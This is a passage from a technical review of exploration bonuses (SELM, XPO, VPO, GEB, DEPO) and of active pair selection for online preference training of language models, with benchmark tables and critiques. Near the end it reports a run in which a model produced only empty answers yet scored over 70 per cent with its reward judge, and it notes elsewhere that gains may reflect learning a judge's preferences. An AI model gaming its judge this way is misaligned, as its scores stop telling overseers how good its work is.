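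Self-Exploring Language Models compares SELM with iterative DPO, which follows the same steps without the optimism term. The batch size, learning rate, number of rounds and rule for updating pairs were tuned for iterative DPO, then reused for SELM. This comparison is therefore much more informative than the one with the original models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

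| Stage | Zephyr, DPO | Zephyr, SELM | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.01 | 8.01 | 22.92 | 22.92 |
| After preliminary DPO | 15.41 | 15.41 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 20.53 | 20.52 | 30.89 | 31.09 |
| Round 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 33.91 | 33.53 |
| Round 3 | 22.19 | 24.25 | 33.17 | 34.67 |

The gains highlighted in the paper, 16.24 points for Zephyr and 11.75 for Llama 3, are measured from the original models. Iterative DPO achieved most of them without the optimism term. SELM outperformed iterative DPO by 2.06 points for Zephyr and 1.50 for Llama 3, about one-eighth of the total gain in each case.

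The final SELM version of Llama 3 also scored higher than the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 33.17. But iterative DPO reached 33.17 too, so optimism accounts for little of the smaller model's success on this benchmark.

SELM's advantage over DPO appears only in the third round. Exploration could not have helped in the first round, because both methods trained on answers from the same starting model. In the second round, when the optimism term had first affected the data, SELM scored slightly lower than DPO for both models. A delayed benefit is plausible, since exploration may hurt performance at first. But iterative DPO's score for Llama 3 fell in its last round, and SELM leads the best DPO round by only 0.76 points.

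Longer answers do not explain the difference. The final SELM answers averaged 1,694 characters for Zephyr, compared with 1,717 for DPO, and 1,948 for Llama 3, compared with 1,930. SELM also beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts, and for Zephyr it did so even when DPO had trained on twice as much data.

The scores published for the released models are a reason to be cautious about differences of one or two points. The Hugging Face page for *SELM-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-iter-1* lists win rates of 32.02, 35.65 and 33.47 for the three rounds, with a drop in the last round, whereas the paper reports steady improvement. These figures may come from different training runs or evaluation settings. But the page also lists 24.31 for the original Llama 3 model, which needed no retraining, while the paper lists 22.92. That 1.39-point difference is nearly as large as SELM's final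 advantage for Llama 3.

The page for *SELM-Zephyr-7B-iter-3* is closer to the paper, with scores of 20.28, 23.40 and 24.00. Scores from different papers can vary much more. Kim and colleagues reported 32.0 per cent for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is higher than SELM's first-round score in the paper, so only comparisons made under the same settings are useful here.

### Other benchmarks

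On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that an AI judge scores out of 10, SELM finished slightly ahead of iterative DPO. SELM averaged 7.61 for Zephyr and 8.25 for Llama 3, compared with 7.46 and 8.18 for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs because scores on this benchmark vary more.

All of the MT-Bench advantage came from the second turn. For Zephyr, SELM scored 7.74 on the first turn and 7.49 on the second, compared with 7.85 and 7.06 for DPO. For Llama 3, SELM also scored slightly lower than DPO on the first turn and higher on the second. This is unexpected because the training data contain only single-turn conversations, and the paper doesn't explain it.

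"Self-Exploring Language Models" also reports results on six academic benchmarks of school mathematics, science, common sense, truthfulness and understanding of emotions. SELM's final average was 58.9 per cent for Zephyr and 65.0 per cent for Llama 3, compared with 58.4 and 64.8 per cent for DPO. These differences are too small to show that optimism improved general ability.

Further alignment could also reduce particular skills. Zephyr scored 47.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after its preliminary round of DPO. Three more rounds reduced this to 43.8 with SELM and 43.2 with DPO. For Llama 3, however, both methods raised the score from 76.7 to 80.1.

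### How much optimism to add

Zhang and colleagues tried four values of α between 0.0001 and 0.005 and chose the one with the highest average reward on held-out prompts. For Zephyr, they used 0.001. A value of 0.0001 made SELM behave almost like iterative DPO, while a large value made it less effective.

But for Llama 3 they chose 0.0001, which had made almost no difference for Zephyr. The two models may need different amounts of optimism, but this choice makes it harder to attribute the 1.50-point advantage to exploration.

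The paper is also inconsistent about how α enters the loss. The derivation multiplies the new term by αβ, but the printed algorithm multiplies it by α alone. According to the Hugging Face page for Zephyr, β was 0.01, so the two versions differ by a factor of 100. At the start of training, DPO gives the log-probability of each answer in a pair a weight of β/2, or 0.005. With α = 0.001, the new term's weight is 500 times smaller than 0.005 under the derivation, but only five times smaller under the printed algorithm. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version the reported α is for.

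While tuning iterative DPO, the researchers also found that keeping the best and worst of the three answers worked better than replacing one old answer after a single comparison. Iterative DPO with new answers beat a version that updated the reference model but kept the original pairs, so new answers helped even without optimism.

### Whether the model explored

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of exploration in the rewards of the generated answers. They generated one answer to each of about 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, always taking the most probable next word, and scored the answers with PairRM. Larger values of α shifted the second-round scores upwards, and scores also rose from round to round. They interpret the change over rounds as early exploration followed by greater use of what the model had learned.

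The histograms are weak evidence for that interpretation. PairRM also ranked the training answers, so higher scores may partly reflect the model learning PairRM's preferences. The histograms also include only the most probable answer to each prompt, so they show little about the range of answers the model can give. One could test coverage directly by sampling many answers to each prompt and checking whether SELM found good ones that iterative DPO missed.

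A second analysis compared the implicit rewards that SELM and DPO gave to held-out answers after the first round for Zephyr. SELM's rewards were higher for both chosen and rejected answers. This is consistent with the loss, which moves probability away from the reference model's own answers and leaves more for others. But the increase for rejected answers means that the optimism term did not favour only good answers.

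The small judge, PairRM, is a particular limitation for this method because optimism deliberately leads the model towards unfamiliar answers, and its benefit depends on the judge rejecting the bad ones. If PairRM overrates an unusual answer, it becomes the chosen answer and later training reinforces the mistake. The experiments also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, and do not check the judge against human labels.

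In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue that bonuses derived in this way can fail to encourage exploration, and they compare SELM with DPO and their own alternative. They trained models for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, about 20 times as large as the judge in the earlier experiment. They then measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on held-out prompts.

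SELM won 77.56 per cent of comparisons for Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, compared with 78.42 for DPO. For Llama-3-8B-SFT, it won 74.19 per cent, compared with 73.11 for DPO. Its average reward was slightly higher than DPO's for both models. Li and colleagues were testing a competing method and used different starting models, so this was not an exact replication, but their results suggest that any advantage of SELM over well-tuned iterative DPO is small and depends on the model.

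## Other exploration bonuses, and whether they explore

In May 2024, two other groups published exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) and value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which add nearly the same bonus to the DPO loss as SELM. The methods differ in how they collect preference pairs and in their guarantees. Li and colleagues later argued that the theory behind such bonuses does not lead to exploration.

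### XPO

In each round, XPO draws a prompt, samples one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, and has a judge label the pair. The new pair joins all the earlier ones. The next policy is the one that minimises

(DPO loss summed over all pairs so far) + α · (sum of log π(y | x) over the reference model's answers so far)

The second part is the one-line addition to DPO. It has the same form as SELM's term, but the reference model stays fixed and the answers in the sum are already in the dataset, so the bonus needs no extra sampling.

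Xie and colleagues explain why a low probability for these answers amounts to optimism. The DPO derivation gives, for the best policy and any answer y,

V = r(x, y) − β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where V is the highest achievable value of the training objective for that prompt. If a policy gives a typical reference answer a low probability, the formula implies a high V, meaning that much better answers exist. In the two-answer example at β = 0.05, the common answer b has a reward of ½. Applied to b, the formula gives 0.5 for the reference model and 0.875 for the best policy. XPO's term favours the policy with the higher implied value.

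Sampling one answer from the reference model matters as much as the added term. Suppose, in the same example, that the bonus has made the learner switch to the policy that nearly always gives the rare answer a, but a is the worse answer. If both samples came from this policy, they would almost always both be a, and the judge would compare a with b only about once in 1,000 rounds. With one sample from the reference model, the comparison happens in about 92 per cent of rounds, so the learner soon gets evidence that a is worse. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both answers from the current policy can make exploration fail even when the reference model has good coverage. Their proof also allows other sources for the second answer, including any fixed policy or a random choice among earlier policies.

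The guarantee depends on a quantity called coverability:

C_cov = min over μ of [ max of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over all answers and candidate policies ]

The ratio C compares the best policy with the data source the learner has. Coverability, C_cov, instead uses the best possible data source for the candidate policies. With two answers, a source that gives each answer half the time makes C_cov at most 2. But at β = 0.01, the reference model in the example gives the better answer so rarely that C is about 268,000.

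With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(N·T/δ) · log²T / T )

Here N is the number of candidate policies, R_max bounds the rewards, and V_max/β bounds the logarithm of the ratio between any candidate policy and the reference model. The bound contains no factor of exp(1/β), so it can be useful for the problems where passive exploration fails. But halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the number of rounds grows as exp(4R_max), a factor of about 55 at R_max = 1 and about 485 million at R_max = 5. Coverability can also be very large for a language model whose candidate policies favour very different answers.

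The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. Xie and colleagues point out that the added term makes the loss non-convex, even for simple policies, and they expect the minimum to become harder to find as β falls. The guarantee improves on passive exploration most when β is small, so the statistical advantage may come with a harder optimisation problem.

### The XPO experiment

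Xie and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, for three rounds with a large batch of pairs in each. A separate preference model labelled the pairs. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0. The table gives win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with an AI judge. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K.

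| Stage | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.46 | 73.46 |
| Round 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| Round 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| Round 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

XPO starts slightly behind DPO and then overtakes it, as one would expect if exploration lowered performance at first but improved the data for later rounds. It also loses less mathematical ability than DPO. However, Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's final advantages of 2.02 and 2.3 points.

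They also compared XPO with a published model trained on pairs made from the best and worst of eight answers, which required four times as many generated answers. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO was behind on one benchmark and ahead on the other. This supports the claim that XPO can work with less data, but a single run cannot show how much less.

### VPO and the free constant in the reward

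Like SELM, VPO needs a rule that stops the learner from increasing its bonus by raising every reward equally. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's answers. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses a calibration distribution, π_cal, and requires its answers to have an average reward of zero, though any other constant would work equally well.

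With this requirement, the highest achievable value has a simple form. For every answer, β log Z(x) equals the reward minus β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. Averaging over π_cal removes the reward, which leaves

β log Z(x) = −β · (average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers drawn from π_cal)

Subtracting α times this value from the DPO loss gives VPO's loss for online training. The new term lowers the probability of answers that π_cal often gives. This term is the same as SELM's when π_cal is the reference model. Cen and colleagues reverse the term's sign for offline training, where no later labels can correct an overestimate. The reversed term pulls the policy towards π_cal. In their offline tests on multiple-choice science questions, DPO became less accurate as training continued, while VPO kept its accuracy.

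The choice of π_cal has a large effect on which answers gain. In the earlier three-answer example, SELM's term pushes the logits of A, B and C by −0.10, 0 and +0.10, as multiples of αβ. If π_cal always gives B instead of following the reference model, the pushes become +0.60, −0.75 and +0.15, so A, already the most common answer, gains the most. Both choices are equally compatible with the labels. Cen and colleagues leave closer study of how to choose π_cal for later work.

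Their regret bound for online training, when rewards are linear in d features, is of the order of

exp(2B + B/β) · √(κ·d·T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the size of the reward weights, and κ is the largest ratio between π_cal and π_ref. At B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 163,000. Even with κ·d = 1, the bound then stays above T until about 26 billion rounds have passed. Xie and colleagues criticise this exponential dependence on 1/β, which their own bound avoids. VPO also samples both answers from the current policy, so it has no built-in way to compare a new favourite with the reference model's usual answers.

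Cen and colleagues tested the online version of VPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger one as the judge. At α = 0.1, VPO's summaries won 44.98 per cent of direct comparisons with online DPO and lost 40.70 per cent. At α = 0.01, they won 44.67 per cent and lost 41.01 per cent. VPO's win rate against the original model fluctuated more than DPO's during training, especially with the larger α. Cen and colleagues suggest that the more varied data delayed learning at first but helped later.

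In a second experiment, they trained Zephyr-7B-SFT with the settings from the SELM paper. VPO scored 22.53 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, 0.34 points above that paper's final score for iterative DPO and 1.72 points below its score for SELM. The differences from DPO in both experiments are small enough to be either a modest benefit or noise.

### Why the basic bonus may do nothing

Li and colleagues first set out what an exploration bonus should achieve. Their optimism condition requires

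∂/∂π_s ( ∂(bonus) / ∂π ) < 0

for every answer, where π is the answer's probability under the policy being trained and π_s is its probability under the policies that produced the data so far. In practice, they use the reference model for π_s. The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes the answer's probability up. The condition therefore requires a stronger upward push for answers that are rarer in the data.

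They then examine the basic form of the bonus, the maximum value of the KL-penalised objective under a given reward function. According to their Lemma 3.1, training a reward function with this bonus and then optimising the policy gives the same set of policies as training without it. The bonus equals β log Z(x), which DPO's change of variables sets to zero, as in SELM's derivation, so only the DPO loss remains.

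The free constant explains this result. Adding a constant to every reward raises β log Z(x) by the same amount but leaves the best policy unchanged. Every policy therefore corresponds to a family of reward functions, across which the bonus can take any value. The bonus cannot favor one policy over another unless an additional rule fixes the constant. DPO's change of variables is one such rule, because it sets Z(x) to 1.

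The effect of the bonus depends on which rule the learner uses. The table compares the reference model with the policy from the three-answer example, at β = 0.1.

| How the constant is fixed | Bonus as a function of the policy | Reference model | Example policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z(x) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward of the reference model's answers is 0 | β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0 | 0.005 |
| Highest reward is 1 | 1 − β · log(largest value of π/π_ref) | 1 | 0.89 |

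Under the last rule, the bonus discourages exploration because it is largest when every answer has the top reward, and the best policy for such a reward function is the reference model. This matters for a developer who trains a separate reward model with a limited range of scores.

SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's answers, which has the same effect as setting that average to zero, so its bonus is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). This bonus is zero for the reference model and positive for any other policy, so it affects which policy the learner chooses, and Lemma 3.1 does not apply to it.

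Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses SELM, XPO and VPO actually use differ from the basic form and remain effective, and they classify all three as special cases of their own framework. Their claim in the abstract that existing bonuses often fail to achieve optimism is therefore easy to misread. The lemma covers a general formulation that the earlier papers used as motivation, not their published losses.

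They object that VPO implementations replace answers from π_cal with rejected answers, whose average reward need not be zero. This objection is weaker than it seems, because adding a constant to the reward can make its average zero under any distribution. A more serious problem is that Cen and colleagues assume π_cal is fixed and independent of the algorithm, whereas the rejected answers change as the policy does.

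The critique is stronger when a developer replaces the usual KL penalty with another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Li and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of such measures, the basic bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference model. For example, with forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, the bonus becomes −KL(π_ref ‖ π) up to a constant factor. This is SELM's term with the opposite sign, so it discourages the changes SELM encourages.

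### The corrected bonus

General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) adds a further term to the reward to offset the pull towards the reference model. Its general form is

β · (average of u · f′(u) − f(u) over answers drawn from π_ref)

The function f defines the penalty on moving away from the reference model. The developer can choose any positive function u that falls as π(y | x) rises and stays above a threshold set by the penalty. With the usual KL penalty, the whole expression reduces to the average of u, apart from constants. Li and colleagues test three versions, which average −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π) respectively.

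All three satisfy the optimism condition, as does the −log π that SELM and XPO use. But the condition treats each answer's probability separately, although raising one must lower others. The next table accounts for this by giving the push on each logit at the start of training, for a simple softmax policy that still equals the reference model.

| Quantity averaged | Answer A (0.70) | Answer B (0.25) | Answer C (0.05) |
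|---|---|---|---|
| −log π | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −π | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| arctanh(1 − π) | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| 1/π | +1.10 | −0.25 | −0.85 |

The −π and arctanh versions immediately move probability away from the most common answer, which −log π cannot do. The 1/π version satisfies the condition but makes the rarest answer even rarer, so meeting the condition does not guarantee exploration.

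These figures use the exact average over all answers. Training uses only a limited number of sampled answers, and the bonus cannot directly lower the probability of an unsampled one. This may be why all three versions of GEB found the best answer in a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, even though that answer was rare at the start. DPO settled on an inferior answer in the same simulation.

The arctanh version is also similar to earlier methods, though its formula looks different. Since arctanh(1 − π) equals ½ · log((2 − π)/π), it is almost exactly −½ log π plus a constant when π is small. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so for whole answers this version is nearly SELM's term with half the weight.

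### Results by penalty and model

Li and colleagues tested SELM, GEB and two other penalties in the same experiment. The table gives win rates against the starting model, in per cent. The uncorrected bonus is the basic form from Lemma 3.1, and the last column gives the range over the three GEB versions.

| Penalty | Model | DPO | Uncorrected bonus | GEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Mistral | 78.42 | 78.42 | 79.71–81.00 |
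| KL | Llama 3 | 73.11 | 73.11 | 74.34–74.98 |
| Hellinger distance | Mistral | 72.69 | 71.54 | 73.97–75.69 |
| Hellinger distance | Llama 3 | 71.11 | 68.17 | 71.68–73.26 |
| Forward KL | Mistral | 51.11 | 47.53 | 51.68–52.76 |
| Forward KL | Llama 3 | 67.38 | 67.95 | 67.67–68.89 |

The uncorrected bonus matches DPO under KL because the two losses are identical. Under the other penalties, it did worse than DPO in three of four cases, as the theory predicts. But every method that Li and colleagues tried with all three penalties did best with KL, so developers have little reason to use the penalties for which the correction matters most.

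With KL, XPO won 79.71 per cent of comparisons for Mistral and 72.40 per cent for Llama 3, while VPO won 78.57 and 71.61 per cent. Both were below DPO for Llama 3. SELM had the reverse pattern, and for Llama 3 it came within 0.15 points of the weakest GEB version.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison between GEB and DPO five times. With the KL penalty, GEB's average advantage was 2.1 to 3.1 points for Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 for Llama 3, with standard deviations of about one point. Across both models and all three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. These repeats are better evidence than the main table, where the researchers picked the best of several bonus strengths. They did not repeat the runs for SELM, XPO or VPO, so the evidence that GEB beats plain DPO is much stronger than the evidence that it beats earlier bonuses.

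Some of the gain may not come from exploration. The main experiments apply the bonus only to rejected answers, so that it does not lower the probability of chosen ones. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to chosen ones, and the bonus adds to this effect. When Li and colleagues applied the bonus to all answers, GEB's win rates for Mistral under KL fell to between 79.56 and 79.78, which removed nearly half of the best version's advantage over DPO. Under the Hellinger penalty, the win rates fell to between 72.25 and 73.40, close to DPO's 72.69.

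Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that rejected answers lie in low-probability regions. If that were true, the restriction would work against exploration, because the bonus lowers the probability of the answers it applies to.

### Whether the models sampled rarer answers

To test exploration more directly, Li and colleagues plotted how probable the trained models' answers were under the reference model. In the last round, the GEB models gave more answers with a low reference probability than the DPO model did, though the paper gives no frequencies. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so this shift does not necessarily mean that the content was new.

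A second measure, the share of distinct word sequences in the answers, hardly changed. For four-word sequences, it was 0.8418 with DPO and between 0.8420 and 0.8448 with GEB. For two-word sequences, one GEB version scored slightly below DPO.

An experiment on difficult mathematics provides the best evidence. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 problems and removed roughly 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B, the model they planned to train, could solve within two attempts, so correct answers to the remaining 12,000 were rare. An automatic checker identified one correct and one incorrect answer for each pair, which avoids the risk that a judge overrates an unfamiliar answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

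| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
| GEB, −π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

Success within 16 attempts measures coverage much more closely than a win rate does, because a single good answer counts even if the model rarely gives it. The gains of about 5 to 6 points are also larger than those in the chat experiments, which fits the idea that exploration helps most when good answers are rare. However, the comparison leaves out the untrained model. DPO may have made the answers less varied, and GEB could then have done better merely by preserving solutions the model already had. The comparison also leaves out SELM and XPO, whose bonuses might have helped just as much.

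### Bonuses based on past comparisons

SELM, XPO and GEB use an answer's probability as a rough proxy for the learner's uncertainty about it, although a rare answer may closely resemble hundreds that the judge has already compared. DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), instead calculates uncertainty from the comparisons collected so far.

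DEPO represents each answer by a list of numbers, φ, taken from the last layer of a frozen copy of the language model. It averages these internal values over the words of the answer and compresses the result with a fixed random projection, following earlier work by Tuyls and colleagues (2025). A pair of answers has the feature vector ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The matrix

V = λI + (sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs)

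records how often past pairs have differed in each direction, with λ a small constant and I the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a pair is then

b = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

For example, suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 99 past pairs differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. V then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair that differs by one unit only in the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1γ, while a new pair that differs by one unit only in the second has an uncertainty of γ. The judge's label would be much more informative for the latter pair.

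In the practical version, training maximises

(sum of log σ(margin) over past pairs) + α · (sum of σ(β log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] + b) over past pairs)

The first sum is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. In the second, y′ is whichever answer in each pair came from a recent copy of the policy. As printed, the formula raises the probability of these answers, whereas SELM and XPO lower the probability of the reference model's answers.

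Since b does not depend on the policy being trained, it affects only the strength of the upward push, through the slope of σ. The slope is 0.25 at zero and falls on either side. If y′ has an implicit reward of −2, its slope is about 0.10 when b = 0 but 0.25 when b = 2. The bonus thus helps an answer recover if training has pushed it down based on few relevant comparisons. This matches DEPO's aim of stopping the policy from abandoning poorly understood answers too early. At an implicit reward of zero, however, the same increase in b reduces the slope from 0.25 to about 0.10, so greater uncertainty does not always mean a stronger push.

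The sum covers only past pairs, so an answer that the policy has never sampled can gain only by resembling answers in the data. The practical version also rescales γ in each round to keep the typical size of b steady, whereas in the theory uncertainty shrinks as the data cover more directions. The practical bonus therefore depends on how uncertain a pair is relative to others, and does not fade as the learner's overall knowledge improves.

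Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently outperforms strong baselines across several benchmarks. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, and the width of the confidence range still grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. They also introduce a diversity condition, which requires the pairs sampled in every round to vary in every feature direction. The condition is mild if a little variation is enough, but it assumes some of the coverage that an exploration bonus is supposed to provide.

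## Choosing which of the model's answers to have labelled

Active preference learning tries to get more from each label. It keeps the usual loss, whereas an exploration bonus changes the answers a model tends to give. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule estimates which pair would be most informative to compare, and the judge labels only that pair. This is worthwhile when labelling a pair costs much more than generating answers, as it does with human experts.

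Selection can also affect coverage. In an earlier example, an excellent answer with probability 1 in 10,000 had about an 18 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 rounds of two samples. With 16 samples per round, the chance is about 80 per cent. But if the learner picks two of the 16 at random for labelling, the judge still has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the excellent answer. The extra samples improve the dataset's coverage only if the model generates such answers and the scoring rule tends to pick them.

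### Scores for prompts and pairs

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) chooses prompts by their predictive entropy, which a learner can estimate from N sampled answers:

H(x) = −(average of log π(y | x) over answers drawn from π) ≈ −(1/N) · (sum of log π(yₙ | x) over the N samples)

A high value means that the model spreads its probability over many answers. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so prompts that call for long answers also tend to score highly, even if the model is sure of the content.

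The same paper scores pairs with DPO's implicit reward, r̂. The score depends on the gap |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|, which is small when the model gives each answer about an even chance of being preferred. Later work has used this gap in opposite ways. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that favours pairs the model is unsure how to rank. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selects the pairs with the largest gaps, where an unexpected label would cause the biggest correction.

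A small gap may mean that the model has too little data, or that the two answers are equally good. More labels would help only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, a learner can train an ensemble, which is a set of reward estimates that start from different random weights and learn from the same labels. The estimates should agree where the labels settle the matter and differ elsewhere. Their disagreement about a pair is

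variance over k of σ(r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂))

where r_k is the k-th estimate.

Thompson sampling draws one estimate at random from an ensemble and chooses the answer that scores highest under it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) chooses the first answer in each pair this way. Double Thompson sampling draws two estimates and pairs the highest-scoring answer under each, so both answers have some chance of being the best.

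Suppose a model generates four answers to a prompt, with log-probabilities of −30, −34, −38 and −42. The estimated entropy is 36, so an entropy rule would choose this prompt over one whose answers average −12. An ensemble of three then rates the answers as follows.

| Answer | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
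| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

If the policy's implicit rewards equal these averages, the six possible pairs have the following scores.

| Pair | Gap in implicit reward | Chance that the first answer wins, under each estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.52 | 0.004 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.27, 0.62, 0.88 | 0.063 |
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.0004 |
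| B and C | 0.4 | 0.20, 0.67, 0.87 | 0.079 |
| B and D | 2.9 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| C and D | 2.5 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.62 | 0.026 |

A smallest-gap rule picks A and B, which may be equally good. A largest-gap rule picks A and D, where the label will probably confirm what the model already predicts. The disagreement rule picks B and C, where the label will support either the first estimate or the other two. Double Thompson sampling never picks D, because the three estimates rank C, B and A highest.

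*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) points out that the disagreement rule can waste labels on refining the estimated reward of an answer already known to be poor. In the example, the pair C and D scores about seven times as high as A and B, although D is not a good answer under any of the estimates. In that paper's experiments, double Thompson sampling did better than a disagreement rule.

Any of these rules can also fill a batch with near-duplicates if it scores each item separately. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore combines reward uncertainty with a measure of how widely the chosen prompts are spread.

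### A tenfold saving in labels

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concluded that uncertainty-based selection often seemed to beat random choice. The largest benefit claimed since then is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and used 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses.

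The algorithm processes prompts in batches of 64. It samples 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and requests a label for the pair with the highest disagreement score.

The researchers measured disagreement by adding 100 small ensemble members to the reward model. Each member sums the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. For answers similar to those already labelled, the trained network can learn to compensate for the random one. For other answers, the random outputs remain, so the members disagree. All the members share one large language model as their base, so the ensemble adds well under 5 per cent to the reward model's parameters.

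In one example of how the score ranks pairs of answers, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Labelling the first pair could teach the model only about wording.

Asghari and colleagues simulated all the human labelling in their experiment with a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. They scored both answers with this model and drew the winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores.

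The algorithm uses each label to update the reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning on many pairs, including pairs no judge has labelled. It does not use DPO. The researchers also add a small positive constant to the training signal, because earlier online versions improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. They also tried online training without a reward model, but it gained much less.

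The algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues then fitted curves to the results and projected that the algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the offline training used.

The tenfold figure measures the combined effect of online training and selection. In the offline baseline, every labelled answer comes from the original model, so much of the saving may come from training online. To isolate the effect of selection, the relevant comparison is with the online algorithm that picks two of the 16 answers at random. Asghari and colleagues credit both online training and selection with large gains, but they don't give a separate number for either. The simulator that supplied the labels also determined the final win rates,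 so the experiment does not show whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

### Little or no gain in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested selection in online DPO and found no consistent advantage over random selection. Their rule keeps the prompts with the highest predictive entropy, then selects the pairs with the largest implicit-reward gaps. Random and selected runs used the same prompt pool, starting model and labelling budget, and each trained for 625 steps. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

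The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. In each setting, the final score was the trained model's win rate against its starting point. The table shows how often selection had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Combinations of model and task | Selection ahead |
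|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 2 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 5 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |

Selection was therefore ahead in 10 of 27 cases. In five of those, it led by three points or less. In the other five, it led by 7 to 23 points, but the random runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more. This suggests that these larger leads arose mainly because some random runs failed badly.

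With the GPT-5 judges, random choice beat the selection rule by 3 to 19 points. In two of the three experiments on general instructions, the model trained on selected pairs won slightly less than half its comparisons with the model it started from, so training on those pairs had made it slightly worse.

Win rates could also mislead. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the model returned only empty answers after 500 steps, yet its win rate rose above 70 per cent. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts, choosing answers at random lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while selecting them by the method left it almost unchanged.

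They suggest that selection may protect fragile models from such collapses, but it did not do so reliably. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with selection and rose by 1.1 points with random choice.

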